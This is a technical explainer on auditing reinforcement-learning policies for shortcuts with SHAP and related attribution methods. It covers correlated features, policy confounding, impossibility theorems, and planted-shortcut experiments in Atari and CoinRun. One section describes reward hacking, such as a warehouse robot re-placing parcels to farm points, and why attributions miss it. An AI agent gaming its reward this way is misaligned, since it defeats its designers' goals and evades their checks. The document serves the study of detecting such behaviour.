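|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
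| enemy | 1 | 1 |
| ball | 0 | 0.99 |
| enemy and ball | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of enemy** | 1 | 0.505 |
| **SHAP value of ball** | 0 | 0.495 |

The marginal and conditional payoffs differ only when the ball's position is known and the enemy's is not. The marginal method then draws the enemy's position from the whole background, where it averages 0, while the conditional method draws it from states in which the ball is at 1, where it averages 0.99. Adding the ball's position therefore raises the conditional payoff by 0.99 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second. The average is 0.495, even though the policy never reads the ball's position. Adding the enemy's position raises the conditional payoff by 1 if it is added first and by 0.01 if it is added second, an average of 0.505.

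For a sound policy that outputs the ball's position and ignores the enemy, the marginal values are 1 for the ball and 0 for the enemy. The conditional values are 0.505 for the ball and 0.495 for the enemy, the same two numbers swapped. In general, with a correlation of $\rho$, the conditional value is $1-\rho/2$ for the feature the policy uses and $\rho/2$ for the one it ignores.

An auditor using conditional SHAP values would have to distinguish the sound policy from the faulty one by a difference of 0.01, and for large problems those values are only estimates. Examining more states hardly helps, since the global importances for the enemy-only policy are 0.41 for the enemy and 0.39 for the ball.

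### The case for marginal values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages and approximated them with marginal averages, which were easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that marginal averages give the better definition. Their smallest example has two binary features that always agree, and a model that outputs the first one. When both features are 1, the second has a marginal value of 0 but a conditional value of 0.25, even though the model ignores it.

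This does not violate the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to the game and not to the model. In the conditional game, adding the second feature to an empty coalition changes the payoff because it reveals the first. So in this game, the axiom does not guarantee that a feature the model does not use gets a value of zero.

The argument for marginal values comes from causal inference, which distinguishes observing a quantity from setting it. An auditor who observes that the ball is high can infer that the enemy is probably high as well, but can infer nothing about the enemy from typing a high number into the policy's ball input and leaving the enemy input alone. Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs as the causes of the output and keep them separate from the real objects they describe. The average output after setting some inputs is then exactly the marginal payoff, whatever causes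 what in the outside world.

### The case against them

Marginal values require the policy's output in states that almost never occur. To find the payoff with the ball known and the enemy unknown, KernelSHAP pairs a ball at 1 with enemy positions from across the background data. The two positions differ by more than 0.5 in about three quarters of these pairs, but in only about 4 of every 10,000 states in actual play. The policy has had almost no training on such states, so its output there could be arbitrary.

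Suppose, for example, that the enemy-only policy is changed so that when the ball is more than 0.5 above the enemy, the policy adds the excess to its output. This happens in about 2 of every 10,000 states, and in all the others the policy still outputs the enemy's position. Yet in the state where both positions are 1, the enemy's marginal value falls from 1 to 0.67 and the ball's rises from 0 to 0.33.

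Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) measured how often this kind of problem leads to wrong explanations in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They generated data points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden binary variable. In 1% of the points, which served as outliers, the first five features read the opposite of the other fifteen. They trained a model that detected the outliers with 100% accuracy, and counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five largest Shapley values. Marginal values were wrong for a quarter of the outliers at minimal noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The marginal method broke the correlations between features when it filled in missing ones, so the model reacted to outliers that the method had created. Conditional values were wrong far less often.

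This experiment used an outlier detector, but Beechey and colleagues raise the same concern about policies. They argue that a change in a policy's output has no clear meaning when the policy receives an impossible state. They also give little weight to the guarantee that unused features receive zero attribution, because neural networks tend to use every available feature to some degree. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) notes that people can deliberately build models whose SHAP explanations mislead.

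Beechey and colleagues' road-sign example also shows that conditional values can fail to reveal which feature a policy uses. The car passes two signs, one reading "right, 10 miles" and the other "left, 2 miles". The direction and the distance each identify the junction, so each gets a conditional value of 0.25 for the correct turn, whether the car reads only the direction or only the distance. For a car that reads only the direction, the marginal values would be 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance, but computing them means showing the car a sign that reads "right, 2 miles", which does not exist on its route.

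### Choosing between them for a shortcut audit

Frye and colleagues show that two models with the same outputs on the data always have the same conditional values. They regard this as an advantage, and it is one when the goal is to study the data. In a test on survey data about drug use, they retrained a model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional values of a single model, so conditional values show which features carry information about the outcome.

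The same property is a serious defect in a shortcut audit. If the ball and the enemy were perfectly correlated during training, a policy that used only the enemy and a policy that used only the ball would take identical actions, and both would have conditional values of 0.5 for the ball and 0.5 for the enemy. The policies would act differently only against an opponent who broke the correlation. Shortcuts that always work in training, like heading for the right-hand wall in CoinRun, present the same problem.

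Marginal values can distinguish the two policies because they are computed using the policies' outputs in mismatched states. The output in such a state may be arbitrary, but it is what the policy will do if a new opponent brings that state about. In the modified example above, the ball's value of 0.33 reflects behavior that could matter against that opponent. But a marginal value averages over all mismatches, including physically impossible ones, so the auditor cannot tell from the value alone which mismatches produced it.

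*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends marginal values for explaining a model and conditional values for explaining the larger system around it. By that rule, a shortcut audit should use marginal values, because it tests what the policy itself responds to. The early applied studies also used marginal values, though not always by choice, because the standard SHAP software computes them.

There are alternatives to marginal and conditional values. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of which features cause which, so that a feature also gets credit for its indirect effects through others. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) criticizes both marginal and conditional values and proposes setting features as Janzing and colleagues do, but querying the model only on realistic inputs. This protects against arbitrary outputs. However,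 when the ball and the enemy have a correlation of 0.99, it would also discard most of the states that break the correlation, which are the states that distinguish the two policies.

Correlation also limits how far a verdict applies beyond the audited policy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being equally good models that use different features. For example, one training run of the paddle game might produce a policy that relies only on the enemy, and the next a policy that relies only on the ball. A faithful ranking has to change between them, a stable one is wrong about at least one of them, and one that declares a tie is incomplete. An auditor concerned with a single policy can accept an unstable ranking, but has to repeat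 the audit after retraining.

### Features that never change

SHAP compares a policy's output at a feature's current value with its output at values from the background. If these values are all the same, there is nothing to compare. Let $s$ be the state under examination and $b^{(1)},\dots,b^{(M)}$ the background rows. For a coalition $C$, the marginal payoff is

$$v(C)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi\bigl(s_C,\,b^{(m)}_{\bar C}\bigr)$$

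where $\bar C$ contains the absent features and $\pi$ stands for whichever policy output the auditor is explaining. Suppose feature $j$ has the value $s_j$ in every background row. Then replacing it leaves each filled-in observation unchanged, so $v(C\cup\{j\})=v(C)$ for every coalition. All of the feature's marginal contributions are zero, and so is its SHAP value.

This derivation holds for any policy, so the value is exactly zero even if the policy would behave completely differently once the feature changed. Conditional values are also zero for a constant feature, because learning its value does not rule out any states.

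A driving policy might swerve whenever a rain sensor reads 1. If all training and recordings were in dry weather, the sensor's SHAP value would be zero in every recorded state. A few rainy recordings would help only a little. If rain raised the steering output by 1 and rainy states made up 1% of the background, the sensor's marginal SHAP value in a dry state would be −0.01.

Such a response can easily arise by accident. During ordinary gradient training, the weights attached to an input that is always 0 are not updated. Unless the training method shrinks all weights, they stay at their random initial values, and the policy's first reaction to rain depends partly on those values. A SHAP value of zero can therefore mean that the policy ignores a feature or that the feature never varied in the data. To find out which, the auditor can check how much each feature varies in the background data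 before reading the attributions.

### Correlations that the policy creates

In CoinRun, the experimenters fixed the coin's position, but a feature can also become constant or redundant because of how the agent behaves. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. As training settles on one way of acting, the agent sees a narrowing range of states, and features become correlated that would not be if it acted differently.

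The main example is a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It earns 1 for the correct goal, loses 1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 per step. The agent can remember earlier observations, so it could remember the signal. But once it always takes one route after a green signal and another after a purple one, it can choose the goal from its location and forget the signal.

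Causal inference distinguishes observing a state from intervening to produce it. The agent normally goes to the green goal only after a green signal, so observing it there implies a reward of 1. If somebody places it there, the reward may be 1 or −1.

To test whether agents form this habit, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one route to the other. They trained agents with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience. The agents' return on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as they committed to their routes, while their return on the original maze stayed high. DQN, which also learns from stored experience, kept performing well on ice when it stored 100,000 steps but got worse when it stored only 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but random actions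 were not enough in another environment, where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door.

Suau and colleagues used small gridworlds and leave open how common policy confounding is in realistic tasks, but they cite earlier studies in which agents used a timer, their posture or their previous actions to judge how far through an episode they were. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five studies that report evidence of policy confounding.

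They did not compute SHAP values, but the consequences for an audit follow from the results above. Auditors often record background data by running the fully trained agent, which visits a very narrow range of states. In another of the gridworlds, the agent observes its column and a single number for its row. Its preferred path stays in the top row, so the row number never changes. PPO agents learned to ignore it and failed when a diversion sign forced them into the bottom row. On data recorded along the preferred path, the row's SHAP value would be zero both for these agents and for an agent that handled the diversion correctly.

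In the coloured maze, the signal does vary between episodes, so a marginal value of zero could expose the habit. The auditor would have to notice that an important feature is missing from the ranking, because the features that do appear, such as the agent's location, are sensible. Conditional values would hide the omission by giving the forgotten signal some credit, because it predicts which way the agent turns. Background data from earlier versions of the policy, or from episodes with random actions, would restore some of the missing variation.

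### The impossibility theorems

Even with varied background data, a SHAP value may be a poor guide to how the policy responds to a feature in a given state. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every attribution method that is both complete and linear, as SHAP is. "Complete" is another name for the efficiency axiom. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

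The theorems assume that some of the background data lies outside the range of feature values the user is asking about. They also assume that the model could be any function in a rich family, which includes functions that behave in a given way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a policy's output stays the same when one feature changes by up to $\delta$, or changes by at least $\varepsilon$. The auditor computes the attributions for one state and applies some decision rule, such as reporting any feature whose value exceeds a threshold. The rule's sensitivity is the probability of reporting a feature that does affect the output, and its specificity is the probability of not reporting one that doesn't. Both refer to the worst case over all models in the family. Bilodeau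 and colleagues proved that for every possible rule,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the model achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. The result applies directly to detecting spurious features, which is the purpose of a shortcut audit.

The proof uses the fact that an attribution depends on the model's outputs far from the current state. By adjusting those outputs, one can construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the current state and any chosen attribution. In an invented example, a paddle's speed is the square of the enemy's height, and background heights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the average speed is 1/3. Height is the only feature, so by completeness its SHAP value equals the current speed minus 1/3. That value is −0.33 at height 0, where a slight movement of the enemy has almost no effect on the speed, and about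 0 at height 0.58, where the speed changes by more than the height does.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the problem is not limited to the worst case. First, they analysed a family of one-feature models too simple for the main theorem to apply, and showed that with certain background data the sign of the attribution contradicts the true local trend between a quarter and half of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, measured how much the output varied, and judged the attributions against that. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that only examine the model's behaviour near the input, such as gradients, did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

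These networks were classifiers and predictors, not policies, but policies that take lists of measurements as input are similar enough to the tabular networks that the result should serve as a warning. However, the result concerns attributions for a single state, and an auditor can look at many. In the squared-height example, a dependence plot would show the whole curve and how the policy uses the enemy's position. The theorems do not show how much such plots help when there are many correlated features.

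Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. They prove that this works when the limit on how fast the output can change is known. For example, one might want to know whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 changes the output by 0.01. If the output can change no faster than the feature, their formula implies that five random queries detect such a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000 queries, which is similar to the number KernelSHAP needs to explain a single state with 8 features and 100 background rows.

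### Does a SHAP value measure importance?

Other critics question whether Shapley values capture what people mean by importance. Kumar and colleagues made this case in 2020 with simple examples. Bilodeau and colleagues describe these as cases where exactly computed SHAP values disagree with human intuition. Such a disagreement does not always mean that the values are wrong, because a correct result can be counterintuitive. For example, a party with 2 seats can have as much power as one with 49.

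Janzing and colleagues answer a more specific complaint from Sundararajan and Najmi, that SHAP can give different values to features the model treats identically. Suppose a model adds two independent features that can each be 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%. When both are 2, the first gets a SHAP value of 0.1 and the second gets 0.5. Janzing and colleagues consider this reasonable because the second value is further from its average, so it explains more of why the output is unusual.

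Huang and Marques-Silva argue on logical grounds that SHAP can assign nonzero values to features that are irrelevant to a decision. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision. Suppose a car brakes if its front sensor or its side sensor detects an obstacle, and each sensor does so half the time, independently of the other. When only the front sensor detects something, its reading alone guarantees braking, so the side sensor is irrelevant in this sense. Yet the side sensor's SHAP value is −0.125, compared with 0.375 for the front sensor.

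Whether the side sensor's attribution is an error depends on the question. It would mislead someone who wants to know what was enough to make the car brake. But a shortcut audit is meant to find which inputs the policy reads, and this policy reads the side sensor.

### The right features and the wrong goal

Even if an auditor avoided all these problems and knew exactly which features influence every action, they could not tell from that what the policy achieves by acting that way. The calculation of SHAP values for behaviour uses the policy and the background data, but not the reward. If one policy earned a high return under two reward functions, one of them faulty, its SHAP values would be the same under both.

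An exploit often needs the same information as the intended behaviour, as with the monkey-punching agents in Kangaroo. Similarly, a warehouse robot that earns a point for each parcel it places on a conveyor belt could learn to take parcels off the belt and put them back. It would need the locations of the parcels and the belt, and whether its gripper is holding anything. A robot that behaves as intended needs the same information, so the two could have very similar global importances.

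SHAP values for single decisions contain more detail. They might show that a parcel's presence on the belt makes the robot more likely to reach for it. A robot that wasn't exploiting the reward would rarely reach for a parcel there, but anyone watching could see that suspicious action without SHAP. The robot might also be removing a damaged parcel. To find out, the auditor would have to track what happens to the parcel next and compare points earned with parcels delivered.

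Some exploits require a feature that honest behaviour doesn't require. A strong response to the points counter, for instance, would be a good reason to investigate the robot. Finding no such feature is much weaker evidence that the policy is honest. If half of all likely exploits needed an unusual feature, and the audit always caught those and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would only halve the odds that the policy is hacking its reward.

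## Experiments with a shortcut planted in advance

Nobody knows for certain which features an ordinary policy uses, so an auditor cannot check whether their conclusion about it is right. To measure how often audits succeed, researchers train some models to rely on a planted shortcut and others not to, then test whether attributions can be used to distinguish the two groups.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

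With a planted shortcut, every verdict falls into one of four categories:

| | Audit reports the shortcut | Audit reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy relies on it** | hit | miss |
| **Policy does not rely on it** | false alarm | correct all-clear |

The bottom row matters as much as the top because false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose an audit flags 90% of faulty policies and 40% of sound ones. If 10 out of 100 policies are faulty, the audit flags 9 faulty policies and 36 sound ones, so only one in five flagged policies is faulty.

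Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, explain why the usual ways of checking attributions don't work when we don't know which features the model uses. Comparing attributions with expert judgement can mislead because a network may diagnose cancer from a watermark on the X-ray, in which case an attribution map that highlights the tumour is plausible but wrong. Removing the features with the highest attributions to see whether the output changes can also mislead. If either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing one changes nothing, so a feature that the model uses appears to be unused.

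Planting a shortcut doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment in which the background of a photograph always indicated whether it showed a dog or a bird. The experimenters had assumed that a correct attribution would highlight only the background. But a network trained on those images could classify them accurately from either the animal or the background alone, so the correct attribution was unknown. A good test therefore needs independent evidence that the model relies on the shortcut.

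### Hint pixels in Atari games

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, planted a shortcut for agents that played Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They used a strong agent as the expert and encoded its most probable action for each frame in a few pixels at the top of that frame. Two groups of agents learned to predict the expert's actions. One group trained on frames with these hints, and the control group trained on frames with random values in the same pixels.

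Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents averaged scores at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

They then computed saliency maps by blurring a small patch of the current frame and measuring how much the network's output changed. For a patch centred on pixel $(i,j)$ at time $t$, the saliency is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\bigr\rVert^2$$

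where $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the last frame, and $\pi_u$ is the list of action scores that the network converts into probabilities. In all three games, the maps showed a clear difference between the agents trained with real hints and the control agents.

The paper shows this difference in example images and does not give a detection rate. Three games are also too few to estimate one, because a method that found only half of all shortcuts would still succeed in all three games one time in eight.

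Greydanus and colleagues also surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched one agent from each group play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Each time, they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Agent trained with real hints | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency maps | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

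The number of students who correctly named the control agent rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%). With the maps, 67.7% also identified the hint pixels as the main information the other agent used. Without the maps, the same percentage had named the ball.

Every student saw the videos without maps first, so part of the change could come from watching the same clips twice. But students who changed their answer generally explained that the other agent was responding to "the green dots", which suggests that the maps made the difference. Even so, 13 of the 31 did not choose the control agent, although the shortcut was visible.

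Detection was easier in this experiment than it would be in a real audit, because the researchers knew where the hints were and the agents learned by supervised imitation. The hint was the answer the agents had to give, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent would have to discover by trial and error that following it earns reward. The paper also reports no scores with the hints removed or scrambled, so the evidence that the agents relied on them comes mostly from the saliency maps that the experiment was supposed to test.

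Greydanus and colleagues did not test SHAP, but a simple calculation shows what results to expect from it. Suppose a game has four equally common actions and the agent always takes the hinted one. Treat the hint as one feature and the rest of the frame as another, and assume the rest of the frame determines what the expert would do. The probability of the hinted action averages 0.25 when neither feature is known. The marginal SHAP values are 0.75 for the hint and 0 for the rest of the frame, so the shortcut is obvious. The conditional SHAP values are 0.375 for each, because the rest of the frame determines the hint.

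The same paper reports two findings about agents without planted shortcuts. An agent that beat the built-in Pong opponent over 95% of the time often won with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent was setting up this shot, the maps highlighted little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent. That may be right, but they had no known shortcut to check their conclusion against and did not test the agent against a different opponent.

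In the maps for Ms. Pac-Man, some poorly performing agents appeared to track corridors but not the ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the reward, where they found no direct penalty for being caught by a ghost. Attribution helped uncover this problem with the reward, but it took people who knew the game to see why ignoring the ghosts was strange.

### What attribution showed about CoinRun agents

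In CoinRun, experimenters plant the shortcut by always putting the coin at the right-hand end of the training levels. They can easily produce a sound policy for comparison by varying the coin's position during training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and it learned to collect coins wherever they were.

An agent can touch a moved coin by accident, so how often it collects the coin has to be compared with how often that would happen by chance. In *CoinRun*, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

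Langosco and colleagues used gradient-based attribution to explain the value function, not the policy, of an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level. The maps strongly highlighted the end wall and occasionally highlighted the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. The sign of the attributions was hard to interpret, since buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes appeared to have a positive influence. The researchers concluded that the wall appeared more important than the coin, but that the maps could not rule out some role for the coin.

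A direct test produced clearer results. It compared the value function's output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

The policy followed a different shortcut from the value function. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value estimate peaked just before the agent reached it, but the agent passed through and kept going right in all 114 trials. If the policy had been seeking the wall, the agent should have stopped there or come back. An auditor who relied on the value function would have identified the wrong shortcut, as in the gridworld where the value function depended on a coordinate that the policy ignored.

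Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had earlier studied a CoinRun agent with a more elaborate method in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They grouped the units of a hidden layer into a small number of features and calculated how each feature influenced the value function and the policy. They labeled each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. The labels included coins, buzzsaws, enemies and several kinds of wall.

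All of these are sensible things for a CoinRun agent to detect, and an auditor would probably have approved of them. The coin feature also affected the value function. In one frame, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin. But this agent, too, had trained on levels that always ended with the coin, so the value function's response to coins does not show that the policy would change course to reach one.

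Hilton and colleagues tested some of their attributions by editing the network's weights to make the agent blind to particular hazards. Blinding it to buzzsaws raised the share of levels it lost to them from 0.37% to 12.76%, with little effect on other failures, so the attribution had found a feature that mattered. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the share to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them that the attribution missed. The edits concerned only hazards, so they do not show how much the coin influenced where the agent went.

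They also trained agents on only 100 levels, which encouraged memorization. These agents completed almost all the training levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones. One agent's features focused on irrelevant background objects, and its smoothly rising value estimate suggested that the agent had memorized how long each level took.

Two researchers then rated the features of agents trained on different numbers of levels, without being told the numbers. On average, they rated 20% of the features interpretable for agents trained on 100 levels and 84% for agents trained on 100,000. This suggests that attributions can reveal severe overfitting, but the ratings were subjective. For one agent, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess the number of levels from how smoothly the value estimate rose.

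These studies did not use SHAP, and CoinRun would be a difficult case for it because the tendency to go right does not correspond to any object on the screen. Suppose a policy presses right with an average probability of 0.9 and lowers that probability only when a buzzsaw or an enemy is close. The 0.9 becomes $\phi_0$, the average output, which SHAP does not divide among the features. The SHAP values would explain only departures from this average, so the ranking would list buzzsaws and enemies, which a sound policy also needs to avoid.

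Low SHAP importance for the coin would be only weak evidence that the policy ignores it. If the coin is visible only near the end of each level, it will have low global importance even for a policy that seeks it. If the observation instead contains the distance to the coin, that distance matches the distance to the end wall throughout training, so the auditor again faces the problem of correlated features.

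### A test that included SHAP

Zhou and colleagues included SHAP in their experiments on image classifiers. To build the training data, they took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned each photograph a new label at random, so that the bird itself did not help predict the label. They then added an artifact to every image with a positive label. The artifact was a watermark, a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a strip of altered colour or a strip of noise. A network that classifies such images with over 95% accuracy must be relying almost entirely on the artifact.

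They trained 100 networks, of which 70% reached that accuracy. They then tested five attribution methods, including GradientSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients. For each method, they measured the share of total attribution that fell within the region the artifact could affect. A correct method would have put close to 100% there.

SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution in the right region. Those regions covered 40% of the image, so random attribution would have scored about 40%, and SHAP's score was about halfway between that and a perfect 100%.

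SHAP's performance depended heavily on the artifact. For watermarks, its attribution to the right region rose steadily as the network became more accurate during training, and was higher for larger watermarks. For the other artifacts, the trends were weak or noisy. This is a problem for auditors, who most need help with artifacts they can't easily see. The methods were also often better at detecting a watermark than at showing that a network had based its decision on the absence of one.

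Real models usually combine a shortcut with legitimate evidence. To imitate this, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability $r$ and reversed it otherwise. With $r=0.7$, a network that uses only the bird can be right at most 70% of the time, while one that uses the artifact can always be right. They then calculated how the Shapley value would divide the network's accuracy between the bird and the artifact.

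| Information available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
| bird only | at most 0.7 |
| artifact only | 1 |
| both | 1 |

If the bird alone gives the full 0.7, the artifact's Shapley value is the average of 0.5 and 0.3, which is 0.4. The bird's is the average of 0.2 and 0, which is 0.1. The artifact should therefore receive at least 80% of the credit. In general, its share for a perfect classifier should be at least $1.5-r$. As $r$ increased, SHAP's attribution to the artifact fell clearly for watermarks but not for the other artifacts.

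Zhou and colleagues find this concerning because SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values. But their formula divides the network's accuracy, while SHAP divides the network's output for a particular image, so the two do not have to agree. This result is therefore weaker evidence against SHAP than the test with random labels.

The results apply only partly to policies. Each image had about 50,000 pixels, whereas many policies have fewer than 30 input features, which makes their SHAP values much easier to estimate. But Zhou and colleagues made the legitimate evidence useless in their main test, so the artifact did not share credit with a correlated feature, as a shortcut in a real environment usually would.

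### When the auditor does not know what to look for

In a real audit, the auditor doesn't know in advance which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed the experiments in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* around this problem. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all the images of one class.

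They verified that the networks relied on these signals. For each network, they added the signal to images from other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the signal. A network counted as relying on the signal if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

They tested four attribution methods but not SHAP. Of the four, Integrated Gradients is the most similar to SHAP, and it also satisfies the efficiency axiom. They scored each method by comparing its attribution maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal, using a visual similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for images with the hospital tag. The first number in each cell is for networks that relied on the tag,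 and the second is for networks that did not.

| Method | Bone age | Knee arthritis | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first numbers show that the methods could usually locate the tag when a network relied on it, and the second show that they also highlighted the tag when a network ignored it. For dog breeds, the two are almost the same, so an auditor could not have concluded much from a highlighted tag. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) had also found that some attribution methods were more prone to such false alarms than others.

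The background blur was much harder to detect. Even for networks that relied on it, the similarity to the ideal map was only between 0.13 and 0.35.

Adebayo and colleagues imitated an auditor who does not know about the signal by comparing the maps of normal and faulty networks on images without it. If the maps look alike, the auditor gets no warning. For the tag, Guided Backprop's maps were fairly similar, with scores between 0.64 and 0.75. The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is only weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. Their maps differed between normal and faulty networks, but an auditor with a single network has no second map for comparison and may not recognize the difference as a warning.

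An experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, provides more direct evidence. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw attribution maps made with SmoothGrad, some saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and some saw only the classifier's predictions. Half the groups were warned about possible spurious signals.

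Among people who had not been warned, those who saw only the predictions gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4, and those who saw attribution maps gave it a 3. The maps made them less confident, but not enough to reject the classifier. People who had been warned and saw attribution maps also gave it a median rating of 3. The only group with a median below 3 had been warned and saw concept-based explanations, which test how sensitive a network is to something the user specifies in advance, such as a tag.

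*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to compare types of explanation when the user does not know the spurious signal.

Unlike these image tests, a SHAP audit of a policy with named features ranks every feature, so an auditor can notice a suspicious one without having thought of it beforehand. But the auditor still has to recognize it as suspicious, which is harder if the shortcut combines features that each look legitimate. The recorded states must also include some in which the shortcut is active. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone checking for a visible signal to use inputs that contain it and to compute attributions for the output associated with it.

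### Trying out an audit on a known shortcut

None of these experiments computed SHAP values for a policy with a planted shortcut, so we cannot use their detection rates to predict how often a SHAP audit will succeed. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train models certain to use a known feature, then check whether their chosen attribution method finds it. An auditor could do the same with policies.

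For example, the auditor of a warehouse robot could add a spare sensor to the simulator. In some training runs, the sensor's reading would indicate the best action, and the usual signals would be scrambled so that the robot could earn a high return only by using the sensor. In other runs, the sensor would give random readings and the usual signals would be intact. After training, the auditor would scramble the sensor's readings to confirm which policies depended on them. A colleague would carry out the SHAP audit without knowing which sensor was the spare or which policies came from which runs.

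Estimating how often the audit catches a planted shortcut would require training many policies. If it caught the shortcut in ten out of ten faulty policies, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, because a method with that rate would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time. The auditor should also plant shortcuts that are hard to spot, because in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, the methods that located the hospital tag mostly missed the background blur.

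## Checking an attribution by changing the environment

An auditor who suspects that a policy relies on a shortcut can run an intervention test, which changes a feature, or the environment that produces it, and measures the effect on the policy's actions or return. If the suspicion is right, the policy's behaviour should change once the shortcut no longer indicates the right action. In the Atari game Pong, such a test revealed a dependence that had looked harmless in saliency maps.

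### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Greydanus and colleagues judged that their strong Pong agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent, because the saliency maps did not highlight the ball while the agent set up its winning shot. They reasoned that the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent hardly needs to look at them in each frame. Before seeing the maps, they thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top.

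Low saliency for the ball does not show that the agent ignored it. The agent had a memory of earlier frames, and the method blurred only the current one, so the agent could still have relied on its memory of where the ball had just been.

Delfosse and colleagues found a more specific problem because they could read their agent's decisions. The agent turns the screen into a list of objects, then computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on named quantities. In the Pong state they examined, the tree based its action on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

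This puzzled the researchers until they looked closely at how the opponent moves. The enemy paddle is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the paddle and ball every 10 frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. They suggest that the enemy paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

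Ordinary deep agents, which play from raw images, could have learned the same shortcut. Their importance maps highlighted the agent's paddle, the ball and the enemy paddle, which seemed sensible. Delfosse and colleagues then made the enemy invisible but left it playing as usual, and the scores of both the deep agents and the tree-based agents fell to about those of random play.

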